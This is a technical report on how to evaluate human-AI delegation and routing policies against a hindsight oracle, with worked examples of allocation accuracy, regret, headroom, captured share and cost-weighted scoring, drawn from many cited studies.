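# Scoring human-AI delegation against an oracle: allocation accuracy, regret and coverage-accuracy curves

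## The delegation decision and the data needed to score it

Human-AI delegation divides work between a person and an AI system, one item at a time. An item is a unit of work that either could handle, such as a photograph to classify or a question to answer. The delegation policy is whatever decides who takes each item. It may be a formula in a program or just a person's habit of handing over anything that looks hard.

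The number of items the human and the AI get right between them is hard to interpret by itself as a measure of a delegation policy, since a team can do well merely because one member is very good. Researchers therefore compare the policy with an oracle, an imaginary allocator that gives every item to whichever party would get it right. This comparison separates the skill of the two parties from the quality of the choice between them, but it needs more data than most working systems keep.

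### One answer stands

In delegation, the chosen party's answer is final. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delegation from assistance and combination. In assistance, a person sees the AI's output and then decides, as a radiologist might with a computer's reading of a scan. In combination, a rule such as a vote merges both answers. The paper's example of delegation is online content moderation, where a model handles posts that plainly break the rules and a human decides the ambiguous ones.

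Assistance, or advice, must be scored differently from delegation. A person who has read the AI's answer may adopt it, resist it or lose confidence in a sound judgment, so the result need not match what either party would have answered alone. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies software that picks the cases on which a person sees extra information, such as a model's prediction. This is still advice, because the person decides every case. The software must estimate the person's error with and without the information, but nobody can judge the same case afresh both ways, so the method needs at least two people per case, one under each condition. Delegation avoids this difficulty because the two answers come from different parties, who can both answer the same item.

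Accepting either the machine's or the human's answer as final can limit accuracy. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task that has four possible labels and two binary clues. The machine sees one clue and the human expert sees the other, so neither can reliably identify the label alone. Even an oracle that picks the correct answer whenever one of them gives it is limited, because it doesn't combine their clues. A perfect delegation score is therefore possible even when there is a better way for the human and machine to work together.

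### Handing over in either direction

Either the person or the AI can delegate. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested both directions on the same 100 photographs, with ten possible labels for each. The AI was an image classifier from Google. In one condition, people saw each photograph and could either label it or press a button that passed it to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers. If they delegated, the AI's answer counted as their own, and a correct answer earned them five cents either way. In the opposite condition, which the researchers call inversion, the AI labeled the photographs on which its confidence was high enough and passed the rest to a person.

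In both cases, coverage is the share of items the AI handles and the deferral rate is the share the human handles, so the two add up to one. The terms come from systems in which a machine acts first, so they sound odd when a person is the one delegating. Someone who passes 30 of 100 images to the AI produces a coverage of 30% and a deferral rate of 70%, although in ordinary speech that person "deferred" only 30 times. Defining the terms by who does the work, rather than who makes the choice, puts human and machine allocations on the same scale.

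### The four-way table

Scoring an allocation against an oracle requires the correct answer, the AI's answer and the human's answer for every item. This includes the AI's answers to items it did not handle, and likewise for the human. These three answers place each item in one of four groups. Here is a constructed example with 100 items.

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 50 | 25 | 75 |
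| **AI wrong** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The AI alone scores 75% and the human alone 60%. On 65 of the items, both are right or both are wrong, so the allocation makes no difference. On the other 35, called discordant items, exactly one is right, so the choice between them decides the result.

The totals at the edge of the table do not determine the numbers inside it. With the AI at 75% and the human at 60%, the human might be wrong on all 25 tasks the AI gets wrong, and delegation could then add nothing to the AI's score. The human might instead be right on all 25, and a perfect allocator would score 100%. In the example, the human is right on 10 of the 25, so a perfect allocator would score 85%. Two accuracy figures measured on different samples of work are not enough to tell which case applies.

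An example policy, X, sends 25 of the 100 items to the human. It assigns the AI 20 of the 25 items that only the AI gets right, and the human 6 of the 10 that only the human gets right.

| Items | Number | To the AI | To the human | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Only the human right | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Both right or neither right | 65 | 51 | 14 | 50 |
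| **All** | **100** | **75** | **25** | **76** |

Coverage is 75%, the deferral rate is 25% and the team's accuracy is 76%. The team gets one more item right than it would under the best fixed allocation, which gives every item to the party with the higher overall accuracy (here the AI, at 75%). Of the 25 items the human handled, 14 were cases where the choice of party could not affect accuracy.

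The same bookkeeping works as a formula. Let aᵢ be 1 if the AI is right on item i and 0 if it is wrong, let hᵢ record the same for the human, and let dᵢ be 1 if the policy sends the item to the human and 0 if it does not. Over n items:

team accuracy = (1/n) × Σ [(1 − dᵢ) × aᵢ + dᵢ × hᵢ]

deferral rate = (1/n) × Σ dᵢ

Only dᵢ depends on the policy, so anyone with the a's and h's can substitute another policy's d's and calculate its score. Fügener and colleagues built their inversion condition this way. Participants labelled all 100 images without any delegation, and the researchers then applied the AI's delegation rule to the completed records. They could therefore change the confidence threshold without recruiting anyone new.

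Such a replay assumes that people answer the same way whether or not they know why an item reached them, which may not be true. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Bondi and colleagues (2022) on spotting animals in camera-trap photographs, where the way the system told people it was deferring to them affected the team's performance.

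### A table from real data

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected independent answers from humans and AI on 952 test items. The items came from eight sources, ranging from graduate-level science questions to transcripts in which someone may be lying. Both the humans and the AI were right on 390 items, only the AI on 266, only the humans on 85 and neither on 211. The discordant items, where only one was right, make up 37% of the total, close to the 35% in the constructed example, and the AI was right on an even larger share of them than in that example.

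These counts depend on choices that the table does not show. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and its answer to each item was the majority among 20 responses. The human answer was also a majority, taken among paid online participants who had worked separately. That majority was right 49.9% of the time, while individual participants averaged 43.5%, so the counts would differ for a delegation system that can reach only one person at a time. Xu and colleagues also excluded a ninth source, a set of factual questions on which the AI scored 98.3%, because it left too little room for improvement. Including it would have lowered the share of discordant items.

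A language model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, so the item has no fixed place in the table. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) examines this problem for systems that choose among several AI models. If an oracle gets credit whenever any model was right, its score depends on which runs the evaluator compares, and cannot be calculated from the models' separate success rates alone. Suppose two parties are each right on half of their attempts at an item. At least one of them is right half the time if their successes always coincide, and every time if their successes never do. A table with one recorded answer per party shows only one of the many possible pairings of their runs.

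The correct answer can be the hardest entry in the table to obtain. Fügener and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet, a public collection that people had already labelled. Some of the work that matters most to Xu and colleagues, such as judging whether an AI's behaviour fits human values, has no existing set of correct answers, so the table cannot be built for it.

### Scoring with part of the record

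Outside experiments, paying a human to answer items the AI has already handled defeats the purpose of delegating. Palomba and colleagues work out what can still be measured in two common situations.

In the first, an online platform automates most of its moderation and sends some posts to staff. It can run the model on every post at negligible cost, but it has human verdicts only for the posts that staff handled. For each of those, the platform can subtract the AI's result from the human's: +1 if only the human was right, −1 if only the AI was, and 0 otherwise. Under policy X, the 25 deferred items yield six values of +1, five of −1 and fourteen zeros. These sum to +1, which is the policy's one-item lead over full automation. The platform can therefore measure what deferral gained but not what it missed, because the four items that policy X left with the AI and only the human would have got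 right look the same in the log as any other AI mistake.

In the second situation, a hospital lets a model diagnose some patients while doctors diagnose the rest, and it keeps only one answer per patient. Given the correct diagnoses, it can calculate the team's accuracy, but it cannot place any patient in the four-way table. For this case, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method for estimating effects around a cutoff. If a score determines who goes to the doctor, patients just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a jump in accuracy there measures the difference between doctor and model. The estimate assumes that each party's expected accuracy changes smoothly with the score, and it applies only to patients near the cutoff.

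Experiments can have the same gaps. In the delegation condition, Fügener and colleagues had the AI's answer to all 100 images but no human answer for any image that a person had delegated.

### From rejecting to deferring

The idea of letting a machine decline an item is older than scoring whoever receives it. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read characters degraded by poor printing or by noise in the device. One aim was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. In the version that later researchers adopted, a rejection carries a fixed penalty c, and the machine should answer only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c.

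El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined the terms now used to describe the trade-off. Coverage is the expected share of inputs that the classifier accepts, and risk is its average loss on those inputs alone. Plotting one against the other shows how much accuracy a classifier can gain by answering less often. Neither quantity depends on what happens to the inputs it declines.

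Somebody usually has to handle the cases a model declines, and that person makes mistakes too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the term "learning to defer" for models that take those mistakes into account. In their example, a skin-cancer model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under the older approach, known as the reject option, the model should decline such cases. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every item. They tested their method partly on simulated decision-makers, since real decisions were hard to obtain.

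*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used real human answers, in the form of several doctors' independent grades of the same retinal photographs, taken to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors erred on about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the cases between them reduced the error to about 3.5%. Some of that improvement came from using the doctors' freed time on the remaining cases, so that more than one doctor could look at each. A table with one fixed human answer per item can't represent human accuracy that rises as the workload falls.

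Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, formulated the problem in a way that much later work has used. A classifier produces answers, a second function (the rejector) chooses between the classifier and the expert, and the loss counts the errors of whichever is chosen. They showed how to train both functions together, so that a classifier of limited capacity can concentrate on the items where the expert is weak. Researchers have since extended the approach to several experts and to experts absent from the training data, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes. Mozannar and Sontag's training records contain the item, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Running the classifier on the same items adds the one missing entry, which gives a complete four-way table.

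## How the hindsight oracle is built

The hindsight oracle chooses after seeing both recorded answers and the truth. It fails only where neither party was right, so its accuracy follows directly from the four-way table:

oracle accuracy = 1 − share of items both parties get wrong

The oracle's score is (1/n) × Σ max(aᵢ, hᵢ), in the notation of the team-accuracy formula. In the 100-item example, the oracle scores 85% because neither party gets the other 15 items right.

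Headroom is the oracle's accuracy minus that of the best fixed allocation. In the example, the oracle gets the same 75 items right as the AI alone and adds the 10 that only the human gets right, which makes the headroom 10 points. In general:

headroom = share of items the better party gets wrong and the other party gets right

The 25 items that only the AI gets right do not add to the headroom, because the best fixed allocation already sends every item to the AI. A policy can still get them wrong by sending them to the human. Headroom is zero only when the more accurate party is right on every item the other gets right.

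The oracle chooses after the answers are known, so it also gets credit for answers that are correct by luck. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* notes that the oracle's score can therefore exceed what any choice made in advance could achieve.

### Overlapping errors lower the ceiling

Write p_A for the AI's accuracy and p_H for the human's. These two numbers confine the oracle to a range:

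max(p_A, p_H) ≤ oracle accuracy ≤ min(1, p_A + p_H)

The oracle's accuracy is at the bottom of its range when the weaker party is right only on items the stronger party also gets right. It is at the top when the two are never right on the same item or, if their accuracies add up to more than 1, when at least one of them is right on every item. The oracle's accuracy can exceed the better party's by at most that party's error rate. On the factual questions that Xu and colleagues left out, the AI scored 98.3%, so a perfect allocator could have added at most 1.7 points.

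If the two parties' errors were independent, the share of items both get wrong would be the product of their error rates:

oracle accuracy under independence = 1 − (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_H)

For the example, this gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.40, or 90%. The table below keeps the AI's accuracy at 75% and the human's at 60%, and varies only how much their errors overlap.

| Both wrong | Only the human right | Only the AI right | Both right | Oracle accuracy | Headroom |
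|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 75% | 0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 55 | 80% | 5 points |
| **15 (the example)** | **10** | **25** | **50** | **85%** | **10 points** |
| 10 (independent errors) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 90% | 15 points |
| 0 | 25 | 40 | 35 | 100% | 25 points |

Each extra shared error lowers the oracle's accuracy by one point. Accuracy in the example is lower than it would be if the errors were independent, because the human is wrong on 60% of the AI's errors (15 of 25) but only 40% of the time overall. Some overlap of this kind probably occurs in practice, since some inputs, such as blurred photographs, are hard for both the human and the AI.

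Real data show how much the overlap can vary. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, tabulated results from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's output and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, so the overlap there depends partly on how the researchers designed the simulation. The other two used real systems, and their counts give these figures:

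| | Spinal X-rays | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded judgments | 288 | 10,580 |
| Human right before advice | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| AI right | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| Both wrong, observed | 4.9% | 13.0% |
| Oracle accuracy | 95.1% | 87.0% |

On the X-rays, human and AI errors look almost independent, but this is based on only 14 shared errors across a handful of images. In the endoscopy study, clinicians and AI were wrong together twice as often as expected if their errors were independent, which lowers the oracle's accuracy by almost seven points.

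A gain is still possible when overlap is above the chance level, as the 10 points of headroom in the example show. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a system combining a human and an algorithm can outperform both even when the two do worse on the same kinds of case. But overlap makes gains harder to get. In the model of advice in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), more overlap narrows the range of AI capability in which an assisted person beats both the AI and the unassisted person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally have the error structure needed for such gains, and prompts designed to make their errors run opposite to human ones had limited effect.

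### Ties and the cost of human time

The choice between human and AI affects the oracle's accuracy only on the 35 discordant items, of which 10 must go to the human and 25 to the AI. The other 65 items are ties and can go to either, so the oracle's deferral rate can be anything from 10% to 75%. For the 952 items of Xu and colleagues, the same reasoning gives a range of 8.9% to 72.1%.

This makes it risky to judge a policy by how often it defers. Policy X, the example from the previous section, sends 25% of items to the human, which is well within the oracle's range, but it scores nine points lower than the oracle because it sends the wrong items.

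A charge for human time breaks the ties. Let c be the cost of having the human handle one item, measured in correct answers:

net score = team accuracy − c × deferral rate

For any c between 0 and 1, deferring an item pays only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. All 65 tied items then go to the AI, and the oracle's deferral rate is exactly 10%. With c = 0.2, so that five human-handled items cost as much as one correct answer is worth, the example looks like this:

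| Allocation | Items right | Items the human handles | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the AI | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| All to the human | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Policy X | 76 | 25 | 71 |
| Oracle | 85 | 10 | 83 |

The headroom shrinks from 10 points to 8. Policy X, which was one item ahead of full automation, is now four points behind. The two would tie at c = 0.04, because Policy X gains one correct answer for 25 items of human work.

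Raghu and colleagues also include a fixed budget of human effort and a weight, λ, that makes an algorithm's error count for more than a human's. If the human in the example had time for only six items, the oracle could defer six of the ten and would score 81%. If λ is greater than 1 + c, the oracle also sends the human the 15 items that both get wrong, because a human error then counts for less than an algorithm's, even with c added. Its deferral rate rises to 25% and its accuracy stays the same.

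Even with a heavy penalty on machine errors, an oracle can leave some cases to the machine. In the eye-disease data of Raghu and colleagues, the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the cases, so an oracle would have no accuracy reason to give those cases to people at any λ.

### Potential and realised gain

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, developed measures that separate a team's potential gain from its actual gain. They define the complementarity potential as the errors of the better party, and split it into an inherent part, which the other party's own answers could fix, and a collaborative part, which neither party can fix alone. In their illustration of 25 items, the AI is wrong on 13, the human on 15 and both on 5.

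| Measure | Equivalent in oracle terms | Their 25 items | The 100-item example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity potential | Errors of the better party | 13 | 25 |
| Inherent potential | Headroom | 8 | 10 |
| Collaborative potential | Errors of the oracle | 5 | 15 |

Hemmer and colleagues split the complementarity effect, which is the team's gain over its better member, in the same way. In the illustration, the team makes 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI. It gets right 3 of the 8 items that only the human had right, so the inherent effect is 3. It also gets right 3 of the 5 items that both had wrong, but it gets wrong 2 that the AI had right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract those 2 from the collaborative effect, which is therefore 1.

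When the team is a delegation policy, the share of inherent potential it realises is informative only alongside the total effect. Policy X gives the human 6 of the 10 items that only the human gets right, so it realises 60% of the inherent potential. It also gives the human 5 items that only the AI gets right, so its collaborative effect is −5 even though nobody collaborated. Its net gain is one item, a tenth of the headroom. Sending everything to the human would realise 100% of the inherent potential but leave the team 15 points worse off than the AI alone.

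Hemmer and colleagues used the measures in an experiment with 144 participants, who each labelled 15 distorted photographs, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. One group worked with an ordinary image classifier and the other with a "complementary" one trained to do well on images that people find hard. Each classifier got 4 of the 15 images wrong.

| | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
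|---|---|---|
| AI error | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Human error before advice | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Both wrong | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Headroom | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Share of inherent potential realised | 58% | 89% |
| Total gain over the AI alone | 1.9 points | 12.1 points |

If their errors had been independent, the human and the AI would both have been wrong on about 8% of the images. The ordinary AI shared far more errors than that with its human partners and the complementary AI shared far fewer, so the headroom was almost four times as large with the complementary AI, at the same accuracy. The total gain was about 30% of the headroom with the ordinary AI and 49% with the complementary one. Both figures are well below the inherent shares because the teams also got wrong some images that the AI had right.

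The two AIs were equally accurate partly because the researchers chose the 15 images to produce a tie. On the full test set, the complementary AI was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%, so training for different errors reduced accuracy.

The measures also work for numerical answers, where the oracle takes whichever estimate is closer to the truth. In a second experiment, people estimated house prices with the help of an AI whose average error was $163,080. Some also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. The photograph raised the headroom from $42,995 to $61,970 and the team's total gain over the AI from $2,985 to $15,071.

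None of these figures accounts for the resources needed to achieve the gain. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a team may need more time to make decisions, extra training or constant monitoring to achieve a very small improvement.

### How a team can beat the oracle

The oracle is an upper limit only for policies that pick one of the two recorded answers. Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that no such policy can beat it, whatever the task and however many parties take part. On each item, the policy's answer is one of the recorded ones, so its error is at least as large as the smallest error among them, and the same is true of the averages over all items. Ferrario reserves the word "complementarity" for results better than the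 oracle's, so even a perfect delegation policy does not achieve it. Hemmer and colleagues require only that the team beat its better member.

A team can do better than the oracle if it produces answers that neither member gave alone. If the AI values a house $50,000 too low and a person values it $50,000 too high, the average of their estimates is exactly right, while the oracle, which must choose one of the two estimates, is still $50,000 off. Discussion can have the same effect when there are more than two possible answers. In an example from Hemmer and colleagues, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the AI finds no tumour. After comparing findings, they might correctly conclude that the tumour is benign.

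Beating the oracle is harder when there are only two possible answers. Suppose a person puts the chance that a post breaks the rules at 70%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the post does break them. No figure between the two is closer to the truth than the person's 70%. Ferrario proves that under the usual ways of scoring probabilities, no rule that stays between the two estimates can beat the oracle. A rule that treats them as separate pieces of evidence can give a figure higher than both, about 78% here if the evidence is independent and the starting odds are even.

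People sometimes overturn an answer on which they and the AI agree. In the X-ray study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the final decision was right in 10 of the 14 cases where the doctor's first judgment and the AI had both been wrong. But the doctors also abandoned a correct answer they shared with the AI 16 times and sided with the wrong party 14 times. Their final accuracy was 88.2%, higher than either party's alone but below the oracle's 95.1%.

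*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports a team result above the oracle's upper bound. On its programming tasks, AI models working alone passed 0.67% of the time and people working alone passed 18.89% of the time. An oracle choosing between their solutions could therefore pass at most 19.56% of the time, the sum of the two rates, if both rates hold for the same mix of tasks. People working with an AI passed 31.11% of the time. The researchers designed the tasks to require collaboration and kept only those that the AI models of the time almost always failed. The result therefore doesn't show how often collaboration brings such gains in ordinary work.

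## Allocation accuracy and regret

In the 100-item example, the hindsight oracle scores 85% and policy X scores 76%. The 9-point difference is the policy's regret. It measures how many right answers the allocation lost, but not how often the policy chose well, because on the 65 ties either choice would do. Allocation accuracy leaves the ties out and counts only the discordant items:

allocation accuracy = discordant items given to the party that gets them right ÷ all discordant items

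Policy X places 20 AI-only items and 6 human-only items correctly, so its allocation accuracy is 26/35, or 74%.

### Two identities

Each item adds (1 − dᵢ) × aᵢ + dᵢ × hᵢ to the team's total of right answers. If both parties are right, this equals 1 whatever the policy does, and if both are wrong it equals 0. On a discordant item it is 1 only when the policy picks the party that is right. Averaging over all items gives:

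team accuracy = both-right share + discordant share × allocation accuracy

For policy X, this is 0.50 + 0.35 × 26/35 = 0.76. The oracle allocates every discordant item correctly, so its accuracy is simply the both-right share plus the discordant share. Subtracting the policy's accuracy from the oracle's leaves:

regret = discordant share × (1 − allocation accuracy)

For policy X, this is 0.35 × 9/35 = 0.09.

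On a single set of records, the shares of both-right and discordant items are fixed, so team accuracy, allocation accuracy and regret all rank policies in the same order. The rankings can differ when the policies are scored on different tasks. A regret of 9 points could mean that a policy misallocated 90% of the discordant items on a task where 10% of items are discordant, or 10% of them on a task where 90% are.

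The discordant share does vary that much in practice. *LLM Router* (2026) studies routers, programs that choose a language model for each question. Some models were right and others wrong on 35% of the questions in one pool of models, 62% in another and 86% in a third. The identities also hold for more than two parties if "discordant" means that at least one is right and at least one is wrong, so a router that picked a correct model on 80% of the discordant questions would have a regret of about 7, 12 and 17 points in the three pools respectively.

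*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "routing accuracy" for what this report calls team accuracy. Its closest measure to allocation accuracy is concordance. Among all pairs of models in which one answered a question correctly and the other did not, concordance is the share in which the router gave the correct model a higher score, with ties counted as half. With two parties, each discordant item supplies exactly one such pair, so concordance equals the allocation accuracy of a policy that follows the scores, except when scores are tied. With nine models, the two measures can differ because concordance gives more weight to questions that supply more pairs. A question that four models get right supplies 20 pairs, while a question that one model gets right supplies 8.

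### Ties and the best fixed allocation

If an evaluator counts every tie as a correct allocation, policy X scores 91%, because 65 of the 100 items are ties and the policy allocates 26 of the discordant items correctly. This score is just 1 minus the regret, and it makes almost any policy look good. Giving every item to the AI scores 90%, and giving every item to the human still scores 75%.

Leaving the ties out removes that inflation, but the 74% should still be compared with a baseline. The AI is the right choice on 25 of the 35 discordant items, so a policy that sends every item to the AI has an allocation accuracy of 71%. The baseline is also high in the data of Xu and colleagues, where always using the AI allocates 266 of 351 discordant items correctly (76%). Their best rule for combining human and AI answers by confidence got about four more right, for an allocation accuracy of 77%.

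Captured share builds the baseline into the score:

captured share = (team accuracy − accuracy of the best fixed allocation) ÷ headroom

It also equals 1 − (regret / headroom). Policy X gains 1 point of a possible 10, so it captures 10% of the headroom. The table compares Policy X with four other allocations of the same items. The values for the coin toss are expected values.

| Policy | Team accuracy | Allocation accuracy | Regret | Captured share |
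|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 85% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |
| Policy X | 76% | 74% | 9 points | 10% |
| All to the AI | 75% | 71% | 10 points | 0% |
| Coin toss for each item | 67.5% | 50% | 17.5 points | −75% |
| All to the human | 60% | 29% | 25 points | −150% |

Someone who relies on the answers needs team accuracy. Regret is more useful for deciding whether to spend money on a better policy, since it is the upper limit on how many right answers better allocation could add. Allocation accuracy is useful for comparing the quality of choices across tasks with different numbers of ties, as long as the figure for the best fixed allocation appears next to it. Captured share is useful when the alternative is to avoid delegating item by item.

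### Captured share depends on both reference points

In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) call the captured share the "recovered fraction" and use the best fixed model as the baseline. Their best routers recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% on four benchmarks, a range that includes policy X's 10%. They treat the fraction as a secondary result because it is unstable when the headroom is small.

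Measuring from a weaker baseline can greatly increase the share of the oracle gap that a system appears to capture. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) tested a program that chooses between two ways of finding documents for a language model, a basic search and a more resource-intensive one that uses a graph of facts. The paper reports that the program closed 81.1% of the oracle gap, measured from the basic search. On a scale from 0 to 1, the basic search scored 0.195, the program scored 0.426, and using the graph search for every question scored 0.472. Measured from the graph search instead, using the paper's higher oracle figure of 0.493, the captured share is about −220%. The program avoided 28% of the graph searches, which may be worth the loss, but a score based only on answer quality does not include that saving.

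Lathkar's percentage also rose from 45% to 81% when the program sent 72% of the questions to the graph search instead of 32%. Much of that improvement may come from using the stronger method more often rather than from choosing better, so policies are easier to compare when they defer at the same rate.

A policy's score also depends on the upper reference point. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) evaluates policies that decide which items should get more human annotation. On two of its datasets, one policy recovered 35–41% of the gain of an oracle that used the actual labels, but 83–93% of the gain of a reference model that was fitted to the test data and limited to the same kind of model as the policy's own. According to the paper, this second reference is not an upper bound on what a deployed system could do. Still, most of the shortfall against the oracle may come from randomness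 that no policy could have predicted.

### Which way the mistakes go

Regret is the sum of two kinds of misallocation:

regret = share of items wrongly kept from the AI + share of items wrongly given to it

Policy X assigns the human 5 items that only the AI gets right, and assigns the AI 4 items that only the human gets right. A policy that assigns too many items to the human should defer to the human less often, and one that assigns too many to the AI should defer more often.

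Which of the two looks worse depends on the denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which lists measures for people who receive AI advice, defines over-reliance and under-reliance as shares of all the decisions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Treating policy X's discordant items as the disagreements gives 5/35 (14%) for items wrongly kept from the AI and 4/35 (11%) for items wrongly given to it. Dividing each count by the size of its own group reverses the order. Policy X misallocates 5 of the 25 items that only the AI gets right (20%) and 4 of the 10 that only the human gets right (40%). The first pair of figures shows where the lost answers came from, and the second shows how often the policy misallocates each kind of item.

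The same list includes rates of the second type. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong accept correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. The list also includes accuracy on initial disagreements, which is similar to allocation accuracy but differs when there are more than two possible answers. A person and an AI can then disagree and both be wrong, so some disagreements are not discordant items.

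Reporting the two errors separately can show what a change to the system improved. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from several AIs. Under-reliance was substantially lower when the AIs agreed with each other.

Averaging the two success rates gives a balanced version of allocation accuracy:

balanced allocation accuracy = ½ × (success rate on AI-only items + success rate on human-only items)

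For policy X, this is the average of 20/25 and 6/10, which is 70%. Always using the AI scores 50%, because it gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other. Always using the human also scores 50%, as does sending a random 30% of items to the human, which on average succeeds on 70% of the AI-only items and 30% of the human-only ones. A score above 50% therefore means the policy has some ability to distinguish the two kinds of item.

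But a higher balanced score can come with fewer right answers. Suppose policy Y places 15 of the 25 AI-only items and 9 of the 10 human-only items correctly. Its balanced score is 75%, five points higher than policy X's, yet the team gets only 74 items right, fewer than the AI alone. The balanced score gives each human-only item 2.5 times the weight of an AI-only item because there are 2.5 times as many AI-only items, and this ratio may not reflect how much each item matters in the work.

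### When errors have unequal costs

Weights based on actual costs are easier to defend. The loss function of Mozannar and Sontag gives the AI's answer and the expert's answer separate costs on each item, and allocation accuracy can follow the same approach. Let wᵢ be the difference, ignoring its sign, between the cost of having the AI handle item i and the cost of having the human handle it. Then:

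weighted allocation accuracy = total weight of items given to the cheaper party ÷ total weight of all items

Here "cheaper" includes the cost of any error. If every error costs 1 and human time is free, discordant items have a weight of 1 and ties a weight of 0, which gives ordinary allocation accuracy.

The previous section charged 0.2 of a right answer for each item the human handles. Under that charge, policy X's losses are:

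| Misallocation | Items | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right, sent to the human | 5 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Only the human right, left with the AI | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Tied, sent to the human | 14 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| **All** | **23** | | **12.0** |

The total is the gap between the oracle's net score of 83 and policy X's 71. An item wrongly sent to the human now lowers the net score more than one wrongly left with the AI, because the team loses a right answer and also uses human time. Policy X's weighted allocation accuracy is 76%, compared with 84% for giving everything to the AI.

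The cost of deferring a query need not be constant. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) assigns separate costs to a wrong AI answer, an expert review and each query waiting in the experts' queue. Deferring costs more when the queue is long, so a query worth deferring in a quiet hour may not be worth deferring in a busy one.

### How papers label the right choice

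Researchers who train or test a delegation policy often give each item an oracle label, which records whether the human or the AI should have handled it. Most definitions of this label agree on discordant items, where only one of the two is right, but differ on ties, where both are right or both are wrong.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) describes a label from earlier work equal to the model's result minus the expert's. It is 1 if only the model is right, −1 if only the expert is, and 0 for a tie. Lathkar uses a two-valued label that is 1 only if the more resource-intensive search gives a strictly better answer, so every tie counts as a case for the less intensive search.

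That makes sense when the expensive option brings no benefit on a tie, but a simple match rate against such labels can be misleading. If ties in the 100-item example are labelled "AI", policy X matches the label on 77 items and always using the AI matches it on 90, even though policy X gets more answers right. The match rate counts the 14 ties that policy X sends to the human as full errors, just like the 9 misallocations that lost a correct answer. The cost table includes the same 23 items but gives them different weights.

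The training loss of Mozannar and Sontag treats ties in yet another way. It rewards the classifier for the correct answer on every item and also rewards deferring whenever the expert is right, so it rewards both choices when both can answer correctly. This works for training because, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the result is still the best possible deferral rule. But using the reward as a scoring label would be a mistake, because "defer whenever the human is right" would send 60 of the 100 items to the human when only 10 need to go.

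With more than two parties, several may be right at once. Shihab and colleagues warn that arbitrarily labelling one of them as the correct choice adds noise to the training data. They instead predict each model's chance of being right and use those predictions to choose between them.

Labels can also come from human judgment instead of results. *MS-Eval* (2026) tests AI agents that can hand parts of a job to sub-agents, and compares their choices with annotations of which sub-agents each task needs. Its under-delegation rate measures missed opportunities to delegate, and its over-delegation rate measures unnecessary handovers. Annotation doesn't require running every option on every task. However, an agent can match the annotation and still get a bad result, or depart from it and do well, so these rates cannot replace allocation accuracy in the two identities.

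Even labels based on results depend on what counts as a right answer. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compares grading by a language model with exact matching against the answer key. The two methods differed by 13 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 10.3 points on MedQA, a medical one. The grading model gave credit for good explanations, while exact matching checked only the final answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* records a human team as wrong if its final answer was wrong, even when one member had the right answer. Counting the team as right in those cases would change some items from AI-only to ties.

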